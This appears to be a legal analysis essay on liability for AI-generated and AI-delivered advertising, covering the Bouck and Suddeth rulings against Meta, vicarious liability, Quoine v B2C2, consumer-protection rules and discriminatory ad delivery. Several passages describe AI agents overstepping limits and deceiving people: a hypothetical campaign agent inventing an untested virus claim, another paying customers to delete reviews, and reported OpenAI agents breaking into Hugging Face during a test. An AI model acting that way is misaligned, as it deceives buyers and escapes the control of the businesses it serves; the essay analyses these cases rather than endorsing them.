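The plaintiffs in *Bouck* had bought shares in a small Chinese company, China Liberal Education Holdings. They said advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had drawn them into WhatsApp groups where fake advisers recommended the stock. One advertisement showed Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America strategist, apparently promoting an investment community she had no known connection to. The share price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 over eight days in January 2025, then collapsed to 15 cents, according to the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District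 of California. The plaintiffs put their losses at more than $300 million.

The plaintiffs blamed three of Meta's tools. Flexible Format picks the images, layout and placement for each viewer. Dynamic Creative mixes parts that the advertiser uploaded into new combinations. Advantage+ Creative generates new text and images. The complaint alleged that the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 variations of the Subramanian advertisement.

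Seeborg's reasoning, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* reproduces at length, relied mainly on the third tool. A Reuters journalist had asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement about making 10% weekly returns. The tool repeated the request and added lines of its own, including a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that Meta's tools would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, but held that it was "still the creation of Meta". If the plaintiffs could prove that the tools had also added language to the advertisements they saw, Section 230 would not protect the company.

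The *Suddeth* plaintiffs were financial advisers whose faces and names scammers had used to promote a different stock. They alleged that Meta had reviewed the advertisements and then targeted and delivered them to users, as Mondaq's *How To Survive A Section 230 Defense* recounts. Seeborg held that, as alleged, Meta had only helped spread content that the scammers had written. He reasoned that Meta's delivery tools were neutral and that the scammers had chosen to misuse them.

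The judge therefore distinguished making an advertisement from amplifying it. The two sets of plaintiffs may have been complaining about quite similar conduct by Meta. Their cases differed in what they alleged, and nobody had yet proved anything in either one.

For the air purifier, Section 230 protection therefore depends on who wrote the claim about viruses. *Bouck* suggests that a buyer could get past Section 230 if the platform's generator wrote it, but *Suddeth* suggests that the buyer could not if the vendor's agent wrote it and the platform only found the people most likely to click. This fits poorly with the control principle, because choosing the audience and budget for each version gives the platform a great deal of control. Its delivery system might show a false claim to ten thousand people instead of ten, and the platform might still be protected.

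Tools that rearrange an advertiser's own material fall in between. Seeborg read *Forrest* as holding that a platform could lose protection just for optimising an advertisement's appearance, and he thought *Bouck* was the stronger case because Meta's AI had also written text. He did not have to decide whether mixing a true headline with the wrong picture would be enough to lose protection.

### Screening by software

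Even without a Section 230 defence, a platform is liable only if the plaintiffs can show a legal wrong. The *Bouck* plaintiffs sued Meta for, among other things, aiding and abetting fraud, which in California requires that the defendant knew of the fraud. They argued that Meta knew because the advertisements had passed through its review process.

Passing a routine review would not normally prove knowledge. Seeborg made an exception because the advertisements were "facially ridiculous", offering free tips with daily returns several times what the American stock market earns in an average year. Meta replied that its review relied heavily on automated systems that might miss violations. Seeborg called this confounding. Meta had chosen to use software for the first check, so it could not plead ignorance on that basis.

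That remark also applies to advertisers, including those who dislike the platforms' terms. A retailer that lets an agent write and publish its advertisements has also decided to replace a person with software.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who has written about Section 230 for many years, calls Judge Seeborg's treatment superficial in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. He thinks Seeborg was in effect deciding when a machine "knows" something. Seeborg could also be read as treating automated review as wilful blindness, meaning a deliberate effort not to find out. Goldman objects that machines now do a lot of screening with no person involved, and that a court should explain why delegating the task counts as wilful blindness.

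Goldman's argument is stronger for most advertising. A jury might infer knowledge from an advertisement so absurd that anyone would have stopped it. But the claim about viruses looks like many honest claims about air filters, and a human or automated reviewer couldn't tell from the claim alone that the retailer had no test to support it.

National Law Review describes another route to liability that avoids the problem. Someone who helps with a false advertisement is usually liable only if they knew about it, but its creator can be liable directly and, under some laws, even without knowing. The federal Lanham Act, which businesses use to sue competitors and others over false advertising, does not require proof of intent. If a court treated the platform as a creator of the virus claim, a rival purifier maker might win without showing that anyone at the platform had noticed it. The article describes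 this as the most important consequence of *Bouck*, but notes that the ruling binds no other court.

### What happened after March

Meta again asked the court to dismiss *Bouck*, this time basing its argument on the plaintiffs' earlier success. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998 bars large class actions under state law over false statements made in connection with buying or selling certain securities. Meta argued that if it had helped write statements that led people to buy shares, then this was in substance a securities case.

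Seeborg agreed on 11 June 2026. The plaintiffs had answered that the advertisements never mentioned the stock and only persuaded people to join the WhatsApp groups. But they had lost money only because they bought the shares. Seeborg held that if Meta's statements mattered to the purchase, the 1998 Act barred the suit, and if they did not, the claims failed anyway. He dismissed the case without prejudice, so the plaintiffs can bring it again under federal securities law.

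Goldman describes this as a familiar pattern in the Ninth Circuit, where plaintiffs get around Section 230 but lose on other grounds. The dismissal matters little for the purifier, because it concerned securities, which an air purifier is not, and had nothing to do with who wrote the advertisements. But *Bouck*, at least in its original form, will not produce a trial at which Meta would have to show what its tools wrote.

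The advisers in *Suddeth* continued with an amended complaint that dropped their claims about the advertisements and conceded that the impersonation took place inside WhatsApp chats, according to *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta called the concession "fatal" in a 21 May motion that was still pending in early August. Whatever the result, a dispute about private chats will probably add little to the law on amplifying advertisements.

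An appeal court is unlikely to settle the matter soon. In litigation about the harm social media does to its users, the Ninth Circuit held on 10 August 2026 that it could not hear Meta's early appeal against a Section 230 ruling. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that companies have to wait until the lower court case has finished. According to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the court reasoned that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued. A platform that loses as Meta did in March must now go through disclosure of evidence and perhaps a trial before it can appeal, which makes settling more attractive.

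Some other courts have drawn the line differently from Seeborg. On 6 August 2026, a state court in New Mexico found that Section 230 did not protect Meta's algorithms and engagement features, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*. That case concerned product design rather than scam advertising, but it casts doubt on the idea that amplification is always neutral. By contrast, a federal judge in California held that Section 230 barred claims against Google over scam apps in its Play Store, but allowed the plaintiffs to try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

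European law gives platforms less protection. The EU's Digital Services Act shields a company from liability for content it stores for others only if the company does not know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it finds out. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a marketplace could lose an earlier version of this protection by optimising how sellers' offers appeared or by promoting them. An argument like the one that failed in *Suddeth* might therefore do better in Europe.

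### Vendors

A vendor usually has less contact with the customer than a platform does, but often has more to do with the mistake. In the original purifier case, the vendor's agent invented the claim, and its engineers decided what the agent would do when told to maximise sales of a product it had no test results for. Section 230 would be a poor defence under *Bouck*'s reasoning, because nobody else provided the claim. A buyer would have more difficulty finding a law under which the vendor owes them anything.

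Product liability is the obvious candidate for holding vendors responsible in the EU. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. In line with the control principle, a manufacturer stays responsible for defects that arise after the sale through updates under its control. A court can presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm if the technology's complexity makes this excessively hard for the victim to prove.

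Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. An agent released in the summer of 2026 would still fall under the old 1985 directive. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the new directive against a private company and must use existing national law.

The directive would do little for most victims of a bad campaign, however well countries write it into national law. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as the £100 someone paid for a disappointing purifier, and the retailer cannot use it to recover the cost of a damaged brand. The exception would be someone with a weak immune system who trusted the purifier and caught an infection. Even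 then, the vendor could argue that the directive does not treat information as a product, so a false sentence cannot be a defective product. The victim would have to answer that the defect was in the software that invented the sentence.

*Mobley v. Workday* offers American plaintiffs a different theory, that a vendor can be liable as its customers' agent. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and says that every one of them turned him down. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, another federal judge in northern California, allowed the case to proceed on the agency theory because the employers had allegedly handed Workday the task of rejecting applicants, which employers traditionally did themselves. In May 2025 she let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged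 40 and over. Neither ruling found that Workday had discriminated against anyone.

"Agent" here means the company that supplies the software, which has its own legal duties because it does a job for someone else. A spreadsheet maker would not become an agent merely because an employer used its product to sort applicants. An AI campaign agent is much closer to Workday's tool than to a spreadsheet, because it takes over work that marketing staff used to do and makes choices while doing it.

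The theory does not easily extend to the virus claim, because Lin's ruling rests on federal employment statutes that define an employer to include its agents. The theory would fit best where a vendor's software decided who saw a job advertisement and left out older people. A buyer suing over a false health claim would need a different statute or an ordinary cause of action such as negligence, and would have to show that the vendor owed a duty to people it had never dealt with.

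California's lawsuit against OpenAI may show how far a developer has to anticipate what its agents do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that the state had sued on the 16th, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Under AB 316, OpenAI can still argue that no careful developer would have expected the attack.

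If a court decides that developers should generally expect agents to break rules in pursuit of a goal, a vendor will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an invented test result. A decision based on what OpenAI specifically had been warned about would help the purifier's buyers much less. OpenAI was also running the agents itself, whereas a vendor of campaign agents could blame the customer for setting the sales target and turning off the approval rule. AB 316's comparative-fault clause would let a jury hear about both actions.

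## The case that existing law leaves gaps

A buyer of the air purifier can sue the retailer, the vendor or the platform, but must prove that one of them committed a legal wrong. Many of those wrongs are defined around a person who said something, knew something or failed to take care, and when an agent runs the campaign, there may be no such person. For example, the rules on misrepresentation traditionally depend on human intention and agency, as Young (2026) points out in *When chatbots mislead*, and autonomous AI challenges both.

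### The argument from vicarious liability

Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, pay for a wrong that somebody else committed. If a shop assistant carelessly gives a customer false information about a purifier, the shop may have to pay even though its managers did nothing wrong. According to the gap argument, this stops working when an agent replaces the assistant:

1. Vicarious liability passes a wrong up from the person who committed it, so somebody must have committed one.
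2. An AI agent is not a legal person. It owes no legal duties and therefore cannot breach any.
3. No employee of the retailer wrote, chose or saw the claim about viruses.
4. So there is no wrong to pass up to the retailer.

*Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?*, by the law firm Clifford Chance and the chief legal officer of the technology investor SoftBank, argues that agency law and vicarious liability "hit a dead end" when applied to AI agents. It concludes that it is hard under existing law to hold anyone liable for what an AI does independently.

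The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, accepts most of this reasoning but not the conclusion. Its legal statement of 7 July 2026, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce reasons that a company can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI. The statement does not bind courts, though Mishcon de Reya expects it to persuade them. If the taskforce is right, the CMA's comparison between AI agents and employees does not describe how a customer's private claim would work.

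The weakest premise is the one about employees. Although nobody at the retailer wrote the claim, somebody set the sales target and left the approval rule off. If that was careless, that person committed a wrong while using AI, and the taskforce accepts that an employer can be vicariously liable for such a wrong. The argument therefore works only when every employee behaved reasonably.

The taskforce also makes an exception for "non-delegable" duties, which a company cannot discharge by giving the job to someone else. Hospitals owe such a duty to patients, and employers owe their staff a safe system of work. A hospital would probably be liable if its AI injured a patient, even if the hospital had adopted the AI carefully. A court would have to extend this exception far beyond such duties to cover an advertisement for a purifier.

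Another answer is to make the agent a legal person, so that it could commit a wrong. Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021), an essay by scholars including a California Supreme Court justice, did not rule this out, noting that the law already treats corporations as persons. But an agent, unlike most corporations, has no assets. In *Autonomous AI* (2025), a chapter in a legal guide, Erica Stanford adds that personhood would encourage companies to disclaim control over their machines.

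### Claims against the company itself

Most replies to the gap argument rely on the company's own fault rather than vicarious liability. Negligence is the most flexible option. The American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to ask whether a business took reasonable care in choosing a vendor, testing the agent, monitoring its output and responding to incidents. It also expects the standard to rise as industry practice matures, so supervision that looks reasonable today may later look careless. The original purifier retailer would have a weak defence on each of these points.

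The vendor could be negligent too. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce thinks liability is more likely for careless users and for developers of narrowly targeted applications than for companies that make general-purpose models. An agent sold for running advertising campaigns is a fairly narrow application. The company that made the agent's underlying language model would be harder to hold liable.

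However, customers would find it hard to rely on negligence, because English courts compensate injury and damaged property much more readily than purely financial loss. Someone who wasted £100 on a purifier would usually have to show that the defendant had taken on responsibility for the accuracy of what it told them. The retailer arguably did so by advertising to them, but a vendor they had never heard of almost certainly did not.

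Causation can also be difficult to prove. A claimant normally has to show that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and an agent's reasoning may be impossible to reconstruct. The Law Gazette reported the drafters' warning that "liability gaps" may emerge for this reason. The taskforce suggests that courts could sometimes relax the rule. Suppose three companies carelessly let their software write advertisements making the virus claim, and a buyer saw all three. Any two would have persuaded her, but one alone would not, so no single advertisement was necessary. English law already allows some claimants in such a position, for instance in industrial disease cases, to recover by proving that each defendant materially contributed to the damage.

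Another reply is that the agent is the company's instrument, so whatever it publishes is the company's own statement. American electronic contracting law already takes a similar approach. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that no English court has decided whether an AI can make a statement on behalf of a legal person. The taskforce thinks liability is more likely if a company presented a chatbot as speaking for it, or adopted what the chatbot said. An advertisement in the retailer's name is a strong example.

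American agency law also offers several ways to attribute an AI agent's acts to the company using it. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggests that a company could give an agent authority through its settings and permissions, or by repeatedly letting it do a type of task without intervening. A company that knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised act may also be treated as having approved it. The buyer could make this argument if an employee noticed the virus claim in a sales report and left it running. Agency law is an imperfect fit for software, because the standard American definition requires an agent to consent to act for somebody, and software cannot consent.

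For defamation, the taskforce asks whether a company participated in or authorised the publication. Having a person review the text before it appears makes liability more likely. That alone would give companies a perverse incentive not to review, but deliberately using AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business also makes liability more likely. If the purifier agent falsely wrote that a rival's filters gave off toxic fumes, the retailer could not defend itself by saying that none of its staff had read the advertisement before it appeared.

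### Whose knowledge counts

Treating the advertisement as the retailer's statement does not show that the retailer knew it was false, but some wrongs require that knowledge or something close to it. Deceit, for example, requires more than carelessness. Freshfields quotes the taskforce's view that a chatbot's false statement could amount to deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it.

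The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2*, a dispute about trades between computers. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software written by its proprietor, Mr Boonen. He had programmed the software to offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at a "deep price" of 10 bitcoin per unit when the exchange had too few other orders to calculate a normal price. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

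In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges, so orders on its own exchange gradually ran out. The system then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough security for their loans, and it automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The only orders left were B2C2's, priced at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

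Quoine argued that the trades were made by mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. If the other side didn't know but should have, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably. But both sides had used software, and nobody on either side knew the trades were happening.

Four of the five judges decided that the relevant knowledge was that of the programmer, Boonen. B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so they could trace the trade to the person who wrote the rule behind it. They asked whether Boonen, when he programmed the deep price, knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he meant to take advantage. They found that neither was true, because his main aim was to protect B2C2 if something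 unexpected happened, and he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm" to know about this mistake. B2C2 won its contract claim. The majority also held that the customers had not been mistaken about any term of the contract, so its analysis of knowledge was partly a second reason for a result it had already reached.

This test is hard to apply to a campaign agent. Boonen chose the number 10 and could explain why, but no person chose the virus claim. The vendor's engineers built a general system before the retailer became a customer, and the retailer's employee typed in a sales target. The agent tried many versions and found that this one sold. If a court asked the engineers or the employee whether they had programmed the agent to profit from false health claims, they could truthfully say no. The Singapore trial judge expected this difficulty and said the law would have to develop where a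 computer could be said "to have a mind of its own".

The majority did leave one way around it, because knowledge that a programmer or operator gains later also counts, up to the moment of the contract. Once an employee reads the report and sees the virus claim, the retailer knows what its agent is telling customers, and each later sale is harder to excuse. Refusing to read the reports might not protect a retailer, because Singapore law treats deliberately shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge. The judge in *Bouck* reasoned similarly when he refused to let Meta plead ignorance on the ground that software did its reviewing. Neither idea covers a retailer that never thought about the matter.

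Jonathan Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. This was easy to answer because B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and saw no reason why traders should be bound by an obvious malfunction just because it happened while they were asleep. By the same test, a reasonable retailer shown the purifier claim and the lack of test results would plainly have realised that the claim had no support.

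The majority considered this kind of hypothetical artificial, because both sides had agreed to trade without a person taking a last look. Mance's approach also suits some remedies better than others. He wanted to undo a windfall and thought doing so would harm nobody. It is harder to justify calling a retailer a fraudster because of something it would have known if it had looked.

### Foreseeing a tactic that nobody planned

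Negligence requires foreseeability rather than knowledge, and the result depends on how precisely a court describes what happened. Suppose a retailer lets its AI agent handle complaints and give refunds. Without anyone suggesting it, the agent discovers that unhappy customers will delete a one-star review for £20, and that sales rise when bad reviews disappear. The retailer's lawyer would say that no one could have foreseen an agent paying £20 for deleted reviews. The other side's lawyer would say that anyone could foresee an agent with a sales target trying to hide bad reviews. If the court described the event even more generally, as an agent breaking some rule, everybody could have foreseen it.

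The UK taskforce prefers the middle level. It thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on the system's capabilities, its level of autonomy and how closely somebody supervised it or should have done. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* concludes from this that developers are more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human involvement. That is sensible for campaign agents, because a vendor that advertises its agent's ability to find new ways to sell should expect it to find some.

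American courts are less consistent in how they use foreseeability to decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care. According to *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026), most look at the particular injury or risk in the case, and only a handful consistently ask whether the conduct created a general range of harm. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the question of duty and leave it to later stages, which juries usually decide. A lawsuit over the same agent's conduct could therefore go to trial in one state and be dismissed early in another.

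Abungu wants judges to decide by broad category whether a developer owes a duty of care, so that a developer could not avoid that duty merely because its agent caused harm in an unusual way. Developers often choose designs that perform well over ones that people can understand and predict, and Abungu thinks it unfair for them to benefit from unpredictability they chose. Juries would still consider the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote.

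The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would help a buyer who caught an infection but not one who merely wasted money. It is also less convincing against a small retailer, which did not design the agent and could not have made it more predictable. The proposal's effect also depends heavily on how broadly the foreseeable risk is defined. If it is enough to foresee that AI agents sometimes malfunction, the foreseeability test would exclude almost nothing, and liability would depend mainly on whether anyone had been careless.

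### Proposals for new rules

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that a company should not escape liability just because its software has no intentions. They suggest that courts could presume the software intended the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions, or could require reasonable care regardless of anyone's intentions. The people and companies behind the software would be responsible, so a retailer would gain no legal advantage by replacing a copywriter with an agent.

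Presuming that a business intended what its agent did would deal with most of the *Quoine* problem. But it would also treat a retailer whose agent invented a test result like one that ordered the lie, and the law often has good reason to punish deliberate wrongs more heavily. Requiring reasonable care instead avoids this unfairness, but leaves the victim with only the remedies for carelessness.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from the problem of employing someone who knows more than you do and may not act in your interests. Businesses usually respond with incentives, monitoring and penalties. Kolt doubts that these will work well on agents that act very quickly, at great scale and for reasons people cannot interpret. He argues for new technical and legal systems that would make agents' activity visible and help to assign liability. Better records would help a purifier buyer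 find out which company's software wrote the claim. But they would not establish who should pay, and the retailer might use a complete log to defend itself by proving that no human had known about the claim.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes preventing the wrong by designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users would benefit, particularly in high-stakes settings such as government. It would also place legal duties on the agents themselves, without necessarily giving them the rights of a person. Those duties matter to the vicarious liability argument because an agent that breached one would commit a wrong for which its user might be liable. Designing agents to refuse illegal actions would be less reliable at stopping the virus claim, because the claim's legality depends on whether somebody has tested the purifier, and even an agent designed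 to follow the law may not have that information. A cautious agent could refuse to make any claim it had no evidence for, but its vendor might then lose customers to a competitor whose agent sold more.

The simplest proposal is strict liability for the business that deploys the agent. Stanford describes a version borrowed from nuclear law, which makes one company responsible and requires it to carry insurance. Clifford Chance suggests compulsory insurance or a shared fund for those who deploy certain high-risk systems, somewhat like New Zealand's no-fault accident scheme. Victims would be paid without proving fault if the business had followed approved practices, and insurers would charge more for riskier agents.

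Strict liability would treat automated work more harshly than human work. If a retailer had to pay damages for an agent's mistake but not for a copywriter's identical honest mistake, it would have a reason to keep the copywriter even if the agent made fewer mistakes. Insurance might also be hard to price. Clifford Chance notes that some cyber incidents became uninsurable because insurers knew too little about the threats, and admits that its scheme would take years to set up. An ordinary advertising campaign might not count as high-risk anyway. Governments have shown limited enthusiasm even for smaller changes. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue developers, after critics said it was complex and bad for innovation.

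### What remains for the purifier

The original retailer has little protection once a court accepts the replies, because its employees were careless and the advertisement appeared in its name. In California, AB 316 also stops it from blaming the agent's autonomy. A buyer who can show that the claim became a term of the sale may not need to prove carelessness, because liability for breach of contract generally does not depend on fault.

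The gap is more serious for customers of the careful retailer, whose approval rule a platform update switched off overnight. If the claim was not a term of the sale, a buyer suing for negligence in England would have to show that somebody owed them a duty and was careless. The retailer took reasonable care. The platform may not have, but it probably owed the buyer no duty, because it had no dealings with them and their loss was purely financial. The taskforce's general answer is that, without fault or a contractual promise, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means on the buyer.

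A lawsuit for deceit would probably fail against both retailers. If the careless retailer's staff honestly assumed that the agent would stick to the product page, they were negligent rather than reckless. Whether deceit can be proved affects how much a victim can recover, because English law compensates victims of deceit even for some losses that nobody could have foreseen. A clinic that bought 200 purifiers because of the virus claim, and then lost patients when the truth came out, might recover much less from a retailer whose agent invented the claim than from one whose manager did.

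## Do marketing rules require knowledge or intent?

A buyer who sues for deceit must prove that somebody knew the claim was false or did not care whether it was true. Regulators usually don't have to prove this, because most of the rules that a campaign agent is likely to break apply whatever anyone at the business knew or intended. In a commentary on Mondaq, a law firm warns brands that the absence of human intent will not protect them. That warning is right about false advertising but too simple for price-fixing, which requires an agreement, and for several of the heaviest penalties, which require knowledge.

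### False claims and wrong prices

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats an advertisement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to the purchase, and it does not have to prove intent. It also expects an advertiser to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. The claim that the purifier removes 99.9% of viruses had no such basis when it ran, so it was deceptive even if a later test would have shown it was true.

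The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 also lets national authorities stop a misleading practice without proving intention or negligence. In *CHS Tour Services v Team4 Travel* (2013), a travel agency's brochure said that certain hotels were available on certain dates only through that agency. The hotels had agreed to this by contract but then gave rooms to a rival. The agency had checked and could not have known. The EU's Court of Justice held that the brochure was still misleading, and therefore unfair, however much care the agency had taken. The purifier retailer was also careful, but a platform update switched off its approval rule. It would probably lose for the same reason.

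Two years later, in a case about the cable company UPC, the same court held that a company could break the directive by giving wrong information to a single customer, even unintentionally. Under that ruling, one false answer from an agent selling by chat, such as on WhatsApp, could break the directive.

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 uses a similar test, and the CMA can impose fines under it without first going to court, as Pinsent Masons notes.

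An agent can break pricing rules without writing a false sentence. EU law requires a retailer that announces a discount to measure it from the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. Suppose an agent cuts a purifier from €100 to €80 for a weekend to test demand, raises it back to €100, and two weeks later advertises "20% off" at €80. Each price change was lawful by itself, but under the rule there is no discount, because the retailer had already charged €80 within the previous 30 days. The retailer breaks the rule even if nobody there knew about the weekend price.

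### Calls and messages without consent

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts marketing calls in the United States that use an artificial or recorded voice unless the person called has agreed to them. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial, although a June 2025 Supreme Court decision left trial courts free to disagree with the commission's interpretations of the act. The person called can claim $500 for each call without proving any loss or showing that a manager approved the call. An agent that calls 10,000 former customers without their consent could therefore cost its owner $5 million.

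In the UK, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 require consent for marketing emails and texts to individuals, unless they are existing customers whom the business gave a chance to opt out. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Advertisers can enforce these rules with a hard limit more easily than many others, because software can check a consent record before each message goes out but cannot check, for example, whether a purifier kills viruses.

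### How delivery can discriminate

Suppose the purifier retailer also uses its agent to recruit warehouse staff, and tells it to advertise to every adult within 30 miles. The retailer has excluded nobody, but the platform still has to choose which of those adults see the advertisement, and its choices can leave out most women or most Black users.

For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on Facebook advertisements and found that budget alone could change who saw them. Identical advertisements aimed at the same people reached an audience over 55% male on very low budgets and under 45% male on high ones. Some users cost more to reach because more advertisers want them, and advertisers with small budgets lose those auctions.

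The content of the advertisements had a larger effect on who saw them. With identical targeting, bodybuilding advertisements could reach an audience that was over 80% male, and cosmetics advertisements one that was over 90% female. This might only have reflected who clicked, so the researchers made some of the images more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the picture. Delivery still differed according to the hidden image, so Facebook's system had apparently classified the pictures and predicted who would be interested before users reacted.

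Ali and colleagues then ran advertisements for real jobs, again with the same targeting for each. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs. They caution that these results describe their own advertisements and not job advertising in general.

*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) found that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements differed by gender to an extent that qualifications could not explain. The study compared advertisements for pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications but had different proportions of men and women doing them, such as delivery driving for two different companies. LinkedIn's delivery did not show this skew, so a large platform can apparently avoid it.

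A campaign agent would presumably make the problem worse. If it writes ten versions of the warehouse advertisement and moves money to the one with the cheapest clicks, it may favour the version that reaches the narrowest audience.

### Rules that turn on effect

The two main theories in American discrimination law are disparate treatment, which means treating people differently on purpose, and disparate impact, which means using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. To prove disparate impact, the plaintiff usually must first show that the practice caused the disparity. If the defendant then shows that the practice serves a legitimate need, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met that need. Skewed delivery fits disparate impact much more naturally, because often nobody intended the skew.

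That theory has lost a good deal of federal support since 2025, to a degree that depends on what the advertisement offers:

- Housing: The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, as NLIHC, the National Low Income Housing Coalition, recounts. In January 2026 the housing department, HUD, proposed to repeal its own regulations on the subject and leave the standard to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Repeal would not overturn the 2015 ruling.
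- Jobs: Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 provides for these claims in its own text, so no agency can remove them. A presidential order of April 2025 did tell federal agencies to give them low priority.
- Credit: The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test" from its rule on lending discrimination from 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The new rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, which regulators had applied to targeted advertising.

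The credit rule may not last. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and others have asked a federal court to strike it down (Kearns, 2026, *Fair Housing Groups Sue CFPB to Block New Anti-Discrimination Lending Rule*). Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the statute (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Many state laws still cover discriminatory effects, and fourteen state attorneys general announced on 17 September 2026 that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections (NFHA, 2026).

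An advertiser is harder to hold responsible for a disparity in who sees its ads than for a false claim. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling required plaintiffs to identify a policy of the defendant's that caused the disparity. A retailer that asked to reach every adult nearby could reply that the platform's algorithm caused it. The plaintiff would then have to point to something the retailer chose, such as the pictures or an instruction to buy the cheapest clicks. Responsibility in these cases probably falls on whoever has control, and the best-known enforcement action was against a platform.

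### The Meta settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act on 21 June 2022 over its ad targeting options and delivery algorithms, and the two settled the same day. Under their *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing, stopped offering one targeting tool for housing advertisements and paid a penalty of $115,054. The department said this was the legal maximum, though it was a trivial sum for Meta.

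The more important term required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people eligible to see a housing advertisement with those Meta showed it to. Variance is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of percentages. If the eligible audience is 50% women and the actual audience is 60% women, women are 10 points over and men 10 points under, so the variance is 10%. When variance gets too high, the system changes the advertiser's bids to win more auctions for the underrepresented group. Among advertisements shown at least 1,000 times, Meta had to keep variance at or below 10% by sex for 91.7% and by estimated race for 81%.

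Meta extended the system to American job and credit advertisements in October 2023 (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*). An outside reviewer paid by Meta checked the company's housing figures every four months but did not run test advertisements.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought 36 pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched on Meta's system for reducing discrimination. The system worked by the settlement's measure. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 tests without it and below 10% in all 18 with it. But the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system on, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In several tests, the system narrowed the gap partly by showing the advertisement less to both groups.

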